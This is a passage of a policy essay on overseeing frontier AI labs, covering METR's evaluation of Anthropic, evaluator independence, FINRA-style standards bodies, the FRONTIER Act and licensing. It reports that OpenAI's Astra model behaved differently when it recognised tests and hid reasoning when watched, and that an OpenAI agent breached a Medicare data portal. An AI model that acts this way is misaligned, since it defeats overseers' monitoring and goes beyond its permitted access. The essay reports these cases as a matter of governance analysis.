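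METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this figure and said the true one could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

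METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guessed, with uncertainty, that AI accounted for around 80% of it. Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures in informal polls, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered these answers very weak evidence. People fill in such polls quickly, and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR also warned that the index mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on less clearly defined work.

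METR saw no bottleneck in computing power, data or ideas that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and did not yet make the most important contributions by itself, but that there were signs it might soon.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and explain which ones depended on the missing material. The public is therefore like Goldman's novice but cannot hear the expert's argument, so it has to rely on METR's track record and lack of financial interest.

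Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of the conclusions. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about. This is a serious reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a government agency or congressional committee that can protect secrets.

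METR also disputed Anthropic's account. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be otherwise, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read the public and private versions of the report, along with other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The disagreement is narrower than the headline figures suggest, because Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR's estimate compared recent progress with that of an earlier period. METR also had results from newer models.

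Still, it was METR's second complaint of this kind. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The company relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions, and its argument overlooked that research might accelerate substantially before AI could do all of it.

### Pay, careers and revocable access

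Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, doubts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that embedded evaluators can remain independent. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the labs pay evaluators similar salaries, he argues, the evaluators will depend on the companies they judge. If somebody else pays them a fifth as much to do similar work beside Anthropic's staff, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Bank supervisors are different, he says, because the law places them in the bank and heavy fines back them up. Anthropic, by contrast, can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes.

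METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by frontier lab employees or at their direction. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC story reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, reports that donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Because METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, it can pay them well, though it cannot match what labs offer their best engineers. It still relies on the labs for large amounts of free model use.

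The comparison with Arthur Andersen fits Faculty much better. Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and pays for its work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. The evaluators' open letter opposed significant commercial ties of this sort. Anthropic says that money for evaluation should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

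Even if an evaluator is independently funded, its staff can still leave to work for the companies they assess. A company may even try to buy the evaluator itself. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an assessor, but Goodfire turned the idea down. Banking has the same problem, and US law makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving before they can work for a bank they supervised. Evaluators could write a similar waiting period into their employment contracts, although some good candidates might then refuse the job.

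Defenders of the arrangement can also point to METR's publications. METR contradicted Anthropic's risk report in the same month that the company sold shares to the public, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that METR simply serves Anthropic. But METR's candour about the pilot study also supports Karpf, because METR softened its conduct to protect its relationships.

Amodei made his promise publicly, so Anthropic would damage its reputation by breaking it. This is the best reply to the objection that access is revocable. The risk to its reputation may deter Anthropic from suddenly expelling METR, but Anthropic could still reduce access gradually, for example by narrowing its scope at each renewal. Karpf is right that only a legal duty to admit evaluators would solve this.

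### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation. The researchers had urged the company to preserve its ability to monitor models by reading the reasoning they write before answering.

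OpenAI suspected a leak about the internal design of its models. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story, reports that OpenAI's security staff asked to examine the researchers' phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then Redwood's chief scientist, and METR had hired him as a contractor for the investigation. OpenAI said that the three dismissed researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Its statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, referred to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but said this was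 not the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers say they never received a written explanation for their dismissal and never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only orally, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a monitoring proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, denies passing confidential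 information to reporters.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The company may have had good grounds for dismissal, since a lab must be able to punish people who leak its designs. The three researchers complained to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, among others, but the committee's proceedings are confidential.

Whichever account is true, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to outside organisations. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to do so. Clear rules would help employees know in advance what they might be dismissed for. Anthropic has said that its staff should share information with METR except in listed categories, such as model architecture. OpenAI's list of approved contacts also gives its staff some clarity, but it lets the company decide whom the evaluators hear from first.

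### Scientific panels

Panels of scientists have less direct contact with the labs. They mostly review evidence that others have published and explain it to governments, so they are useful for establishing what researchers know but poorly placed to discover what a company is hiding.

The International AI Safety Report is the best established example of such a body. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, leads it. Britain provides the secretariat. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) back the report, but the scientists who write it control its content.

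The first edition appeared in January 2025. By October, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had concluded in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that one report a year was not enough, and published an interim update. They cited a study in which the length of software tasks that the best systems could complete in half of their attempts grew from about 40 minutes to more than two hours between January and August. The update gets findings out sooner, but the writers still depend on what labs and evaluators choose to publish. If Anthropic had not invited METR in, a panel like this could not have measured the acceleration.

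The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The secretary-general draws up a shortlist and member states appoint the members. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, fund the panel.

When the panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden asked how anyone could verify its independence. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Jason Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted that the report named the panel's donors but not the amounts or conditions of their donations, and included no declarations of members' interests. It was also unclear whether governments could filter the panel's findings. Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, and the Umeå researchers consider this the most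 serious problem for that body's independence.

Some of the Umeå researchers' criticism concerned the science. The panel was supposed to document disagreement, but it presented a broad consensus and said only that no member endorsed every point. It warned that developers do many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relied heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do. The researchers wanted the panel to publish each member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does for its experts, along with minority opinions and a clear method for reaching conclusions. They did not claim that anyone had captured the panel. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN body that recommended creating it.

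The European Union's AI Act created a scientific panel whose reports can have legal consequences. The European Commission selects the members, who must be independent of AI providers and publish declarations of interests. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for such models. It can also send one if it thinks a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, which bring extra duties for the model's provider. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

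The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model and require the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a company that refuses. The panel cannot do any of this itself, though it can ask the Commission to request information from a company on its behalf. The Commission does not have to act on an alert. Because the Act largely excludes research done before a model reaches the market, an alert may also come too late for a danger that arises while a company is using a model internally.

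### When a report changes conduct

Labs act most readily on an examiner's findings when they share the examiner's goal and the fix takes little work. OpenAI gained nothing from leaving ChatGPT Agent open to attackers, so CAISI did not need the power to order fixes for the flaws it found.

Publicity can achieve more, at least for a while. METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack in late August 2026, and within days Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned about AI. Soon afterwards, Amodei and Altman endorsed both slower development and embedded evaluators. The attack had a real victim and people outside the field could understand it, so the labs had to respond. They promised less once attention moved to the details of contracts.

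Reports have much less effect when a lab would lose its lead by acting on them. Five days after METR published its estimate of the acceleration, Anthropic stated in an amended stock-market filing that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. The admission was significant, but METR could not make Anthropic slow down. Amodei himself argues that limits on the pace of progress require coordination among companies, with government support. Even when an evaluator shows that a lab is accelerating, it cannot assure the lab that its rivals would stop too.

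A report is also more likely to matter if someone with the power to act has to read it. The EU panel sends its alerts to an office that can open an investigation, whereas the UN panel addresses 193 governments, none of which has to reply. METR's full findings on Anthropic went only to Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the unredacted report from Anthropic. Legislators could then question METR and Anthropic about the evidence without publishing details that might help a competitor.

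## Industry-funded standards bodies under government oversight

METR could show that Anthropic's research was accelerating, but it had no rule to apply and no way to penalise the company. A self-regulatory organisation makes rules for the firms in an industry and can penalise those that break them. The industry funds it, and a government agency usually supervises it. AI executives who propose one generally have in mind the US Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices more than 3,000 firms that trade securities for customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency responsible for financial markets, supervises FINRA.

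### How FINRA makes and enforces a rule

FINRA is a private non-profit, but federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to join. Public members must outnumber industry members on its Board of Governors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

FINRA's staff draft a new rule, consult committees from member firms and often publish the draft for comment. The board then votes. FINRA (2025) reported that the board approved three proposals at its December 2025 meeting, on subjects that included protecting customers from financial exploitation.

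After its board approves a rule, FINRA must file the proposal with the SEC before the rule can take effect. The SEC publishes the proposal and takes comments from anyone. It must approve the rule if it is consistent with the securities laws and reject it otherwise. The SEC normally has 45 days to decide, but a disputed proposal can take up to 240. Some changes, including many to fees, take effect when FINRA files them, though the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

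FINRA's examiners inspect each firm every one to four years, depending on how risky the firm is. Firms must hand over records and their employees must answer questions, and FINRA can bar people who refuse from the industry. Most disciplinary cases end in a settlement. If a firm contests the charges, the case goes to a panel, usually made up of a hearing officer who works for FINRA and two people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

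In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The judges doubted that the Constitution lets a private body put a company out of business without government supervision.

### Fines, refunds and repeat offenders

FINRA brought 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, 22% fewer than the 552 it brought in 2024, according to a law firm's count reported in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). The number has fallen steadily over the past decade. Firms may be behaving better or FINRA may be less strict, but it is impossible to tell which from the totals alone.

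FINRA's fines totaled $74.2 million in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. Member firms took in $776.8 billion that year, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*, so they paid about $1 in fines for every $10,000 of revenue. The fines were also smaller than the $100 million that FINRA refunded to its members in March 2026 because it had earned more than it expected, as Shaw reported in *FINRA refunding $100M to member firms on March 31*.

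The refund is weaker evidence against FINRA than it appears. FINRA relies on fees, and its *Financial Reports and Policies* projects operating revenue of $1,623.4 million for 2026. In its budget summary, FINRA (2026) says that it assumes no income from fines and can meet its goals without imposing any. This removes a financial motive for fining firms.

Brokers' records provide better evidence. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied American financial advisers between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. Roughly half of offenders lost their jobs, but 44% of those found work in the industry within a year. FINRA could have barred many of these advisers. But the study could not show that a government agency would have been stricter,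 and examiners from both FINRA and the SEC missed Bernard Madoff's fraud.

### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in July 2026. In June the US government had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and now chairs DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

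Hassabis set out his plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would work as follows:

1. The United States sets up a standards body under federal oversight. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted most of the board to be independent, with winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) alongside people from industry, government and open-source development.
2. Industry provides most of the money, which has to cover expert staff and the computing power for large-scale tests.
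3. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability. A model that scores above certain thresholds is "Frontier-class" and its developer becomes a "Frontier Lab". The body encourages these labs to publish technical details, protect their systems, vet key staff and fund safety research.
4. Labs voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. The body tests them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for signs of deception, working with federal agencies and national laboratories where security is at stake. It updates the tests about every quarter. The labs help to design them at first, but later the body writes its own and keeps them secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass.
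5. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model must pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States. This applies to foreign and open models too.
6. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

Hassabis did not say who would decide that the tests were reliable enough to become compulsory. If the labs had a say, they could keep the scheme voluntary by finding fault with the tests. The 30 days are also a maximum, and short compared with the four months Apollo Research has to study one set of questions at OpenAI.

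The larger weakness is that the review comes just before release, when labs may already be using the model internally. Only the power to coordinate a slowdown would clearly affect research inside the labs, and Hassabis described it in a single clause.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal modeled on FINRA that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Officials drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg advised Trump against a standards body, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). Jensen Huang also opposed new rules.

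The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies on a standards body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three planned to start it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

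李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of that report, adds that the White House had told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how labs should carry out their existing promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which some members thought had too few resources. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plan did not yet explain how enforcement would work.

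Possible leaders under discussion included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano were possible scientific advisers, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, so he already has ties to one of the companies and to the government's testers.

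The authority does not appear to have launched. The Information described a plan, and by 5 December 2026 no major news organisation seems to have reported the authority's opening. Its target date had not yet passed. The White House accord came five days after The Information's story and did not create the authority or put any agency in charge of it.

### Private certifiers and licensed verifiers

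In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball proposes that several private certifiers compete under government authorisation and oversight. Developers could choose whether to join one. The certifier would check that a developer met a higher standard of care than the law otherwise requires. In return, the developer would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people for harm) when customers misused its models. If a criminal used a certified company's model to plan a cyberattack, the victims generally could not sue the company for damages.

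Ball argues that nobody yet knows the best way to govern frontier AI, so different methods should compete. He would also have certifiers examine whole companies, including their internal models and research practices. This would cover more of the research than Hassabis's pre-release review.

When certifiers compete, a company can look for the most lenient one, which could start a race to the bottom. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, and the government could refuse to authorise a bad certifier. But the reward for joining also harms the public, because victims lose a claim against a wealthy company, and lawsuits are one of the few ways outsiders can hold a lab accountable. The exchange is worthwhile only if certification prevents more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have.

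The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, adopts the idea of competing private assessors but makes assessment compulsory for the largest companies. A developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation if, over three years, it both has revenue above $5 billion and spends at least $10 billion on AI development. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license these organisations.

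The verifier can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, it reports to the company and the government at the same time, so the company cannot edit the findings first. The company has 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the response is adequate. These rules cover internal deployment as well as release. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary, not the verifier, can then issue an emergency order.

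A developer would still choose its own verifier, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill requires the under secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company ignored. This exception gives verifiers a good incentive to report problems in writing. The threat of revocation works less well for rare catastrophes, because a lax verifier could collect fees for years before anything exposed its mistakes.

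Verifiers would also have to make a political judgement, because the bill defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Weighing the danger of a pandemic against cheaper software or faster drug discovery means deciding who should bear a risk and who should benefit from it. Tucker's conditions would leave that choice to elected politicians.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, praised the bill but wanted the government to be able to intervene before a catastrophe was imminent. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his plan. OpenAI supports the independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, contrasts the under secretary's long list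 of duties with the one-sentence definition that establishes the position. Congress had not passed this bill or any similar one by late November, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

### Speed, talent and money

Supporters of industry-funded bodies argue that these bodies can change their rules faster than a government agency can. This is partly true of FINRA, but the SEC's review of its rule changes can take most of a year, while Hassabis wants new tests every quarter. An agency could approve a general standard and let the private body update the tests. This would save time, but small technical changes can matter a great deal. For example, lowering a test's pass mark from 80% to 70% may allow a model that failed in March to pass in June.

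A private body can also pay its staff more than the ordinary federal pay scale allows. A Council on Foreign Relations paper, two of whose authors held senior AI posts in government, describes people who can test frontier models well as the scarcest resource. Higher pay would help recruit them, but a government regulator could offer it too. Congress has already exempted the SEC from the ordinary scale so that the agency can compete for financial experts.

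A government can fund a public agency by charging companies fees, as the US does with its Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so industry funding does not require private control. A private body may be quicker to set up when legislators will not create or fund an agency, which was a serious advantage in 2026. Yet Hassabis had hoped his standards body would be working before the end of that year, and its private successor was still a plan in the autumn.

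### Capture and new entrants

FINRA is less exposed to capture by any single firm than an AI standards body would be. It collects compulsory fees from thousands of members, and no broker can threaten its budget by leaving. If three labs funded an AI standards authority through equal voluntary contributions, losing one would cut its income by a third, so the authority would find it hard to fail any of their flagship models.

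The Council on Foreign Relations paper compares companies that pay their own evaluators with the banks that paid agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. It also warns that a board's public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time, so a board that starts with an independent majority may not keep it. It proposes letting companies pay for shared testing equipment, while only neutral funders would pay the people who define "safe".

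The worry for a new AI company is that established competitors will use safety standards to hold it back. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, argues that a company that helps set a threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. The founders might, for example, require a kind of monitoring that is easy for a company that runs its models on its own servers but impossible for one that publishes its weights. There could be good safety reasons for the rule, which makes an anticompetitive motive hard to prove.

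Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, so most start-ups would face no new costs. The private authority was expected to leave out Meta and many open-source developers at first, but once their models were capable enough, it could apply standards to them that their competitors had written. Giving these developers seats from the start would reduce this problem, but it would also give votes to companies that may want weak standards.

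### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. Companies could probably defend an agreement on how to test for biological risks, but an agreement to develop products more slowly would carry much more legal risk, because customers normally benefit when rivals race to improve.

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of paying customers. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal pact when they publicly endorsed a slowdown on 12 September (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, but Altman thought the companies could begin without one. Companies later sought a broad exemption from Congress and federal regulators that would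 cover a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

Two Supreme Court cases about stock exchanges show why government supervision matters for industry-funded standards bodies. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to an outside broker without giving him a hearing. The Court allowed his antitrust claim, partly because the SEC had no power to review the order. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the exchange had fixed its members' commission rates, which would ordinarily be a clear antitrust violation. The Court held that antitrust law did not apply because Congress had given the SEC authority over those rates and the SEC had actively used it.

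A private AI authority would be closer to the exchange in *Silver*. If it refused to certify a rival's model or asked labs to pause, no government agency would have reviewed the decision. So the coordinated slowdown, the most powerful part of Hassabis's plan, depends most on government involvement, which the companies' version lacks.

### FINRA without the SEC

A standards authority could copy FINRA's board, fees and disciplinary panels and still lack much of its public accountability. FINRA must justify its rules to the SEC, which can overrule it. The SEC answers to Congress, the courts and a president who, since *Slaughter*, can probably remove its commissioners at will. Without an agency like the SEC above it, the authority would answer mainly to the companies that founded it. A lab that disliked a decision could also resign, whereas a broker that leaves FINRA generally has to stop dealing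 with the public.

Pressure from other companies can still have some effect. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* recommends this precedent to AI companies. The operators had a strong motive, because one company's accident could turn the public against all of them. But they also answered to a government regulator. The institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The company replaced its top executives only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that staff were sleeping in the control room and shut the plant in 1987.

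The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could supply a little of the missing pressure, since it can act against companies that deceive customers about their safety practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The FTC could punish a lab for falsely advertising that it met the authority's standards, but could not easily object that the standards were too weak.

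Private standards may also gain legal force later. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to include "widely-accepted" industry practices in their safety frameworks. If Congress passed it after the authority had begun work, the authority's standards could become the obvious practices to adopt. The under secretary would set minimum requirements and could demand more, but would start from a text that three companies had written without public comment or agency approval.

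## Public authorities with the power to block a model

A licensing authority is a public body whose permission a company legally needs to start or continue an activity. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce step in when a catastrophe was imminent, but a licensing authority would decide earlier, while the danger was still uncertain. China comes closest to having a licensing authority for AI. Companies there must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before they offer a chatbot to the public, mostly so that the state can control what chatbots say about politics. The rule does not cover models a company uses only for its own research.

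American proposals tend to draw on aviation regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify the design of a new airliner before it can carry passengers. Anthropic published a legislative framework alongside his essay in June 2026, about a week after OpenAI released its own federal blueprint.

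### From trigger to revocation

A law first has to define which models need permission. Many rules use the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), because a lab can estimate the total before training starts. The EU's AI Act and Anthropic's framework both use a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) object that such criteria soon go out of date, and that a system's abilities also depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. They would regulate large frontier AI companies rather than individual models.

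Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* combines the two approaches. Its proposed rules would cover models above the threshold only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Between reviews, the rules would not cover a smaller company that had found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

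The developer then submits evidence for review. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies would keep developers from choosing a lenient one, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets developers choose their own. Amodei would accept either government testers or private ones that the government authorises and inspects.

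Aviation is a cautionary example. The FAA lets manufacturers' own engineers do much of its certification work. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators found that Boeing had withheld important information from the agency about the plane's flight-control software.

The law must also settle whether developers have to prove that a model is safe or the government has to prove that it is dangerous. An aircraft manufacturer has to show the FAA that its design meets the rules. Amodei's proposal is weaker than his comparison suggests, because the government could block a model only after determining that its risks were unacceptable. The difference matters when tests are inconclusive. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes tests in which OpenAI's Astra model recognised about half the time that it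 was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it. An authority that required proof of safety would have had to block the release, but one that needed proof of danger would have had no grounds to do so.

A deadline raises a similar problem. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, before public release. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. A president who wanted weaker oversight could therefore understaff CAISI. If a model instead stayed blocked until the authority answered, a president could punish a company by stopping the authority from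 answering. A legislature could allow one extension, with published reasons, and then let either side go to court.

Under OpenAI's plan, the developer would decide whether to release a model even when CAISI finished on time. CAISI would recommend safeguards, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. OpenAI writes in the same document that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to any one company, yet its plan would let each company decide on releases it profits from. Under Anthropic's framework, the government could block a release and impose fines tied to worldwide revenue, with higher fines for repeated violations.

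A company whose model is blocked needs a quick appeal, and aviation law offers a good procedure. If the FAA revokes a certificate by emergency order, the holder has 48 hours to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, to decide whether there is an emergency. The board must answer within five days and normally decide the whole appeal within 60. The certificate stays revoked in the meantime unless the board finds no emergency.

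An authority must also be able to withdraw permission when someone discovers a new danger. This is fairly easy while a company runs the model on its own servers. But nobody can recall published weights, so an authority would need stronger evidence of safety before allowing publication.

### Europe, Australia and the Sanders-Casar bill

The European Union already has some of these powers. Since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission can order a model off the market. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge its decisions at the EU's Court of Justice.

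The Commission can intervene, but companies do not need EU approval before releasing a model. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, so the Commission may hear about the model before training ends.

| | Anthropic, June 2026 | OpenAI, June 2026 | EU AI Act | Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
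| Main tester | Independent evaluators | CAISI | The developer, then the AI Office if it investigates | Government agencies or testers they license |
| Can the government stop a release? | Yes | No | Yes, mainly after the model reaches the market | Yes |
| Can it stop training or internal use? | The blocking power is for deployments | No, but assessors would report on internal use | Mostly not | Yes |

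Australia announced its own regulator in November 2026. According to Information Age, an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September. An Australian regulator could keep a dangerous model out of the country's products, but it would struggle to stop a training run in California. Countries without frontier labs can regulate market access much more easily than research.

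In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress itself to decide whether superintelligent AI may be built. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The bill would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, Reason reported in November.

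A ban fits Tucker's conditions for delegation better than a general licence does, because elected politicians choose how much risk the country accepts. But officials would still have to decide whether a particular system had the forbidden traits. Reason argued that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. If so, officials would have a great deal of discretion over exceptions and definitions.

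### Limits on training and self-improvement

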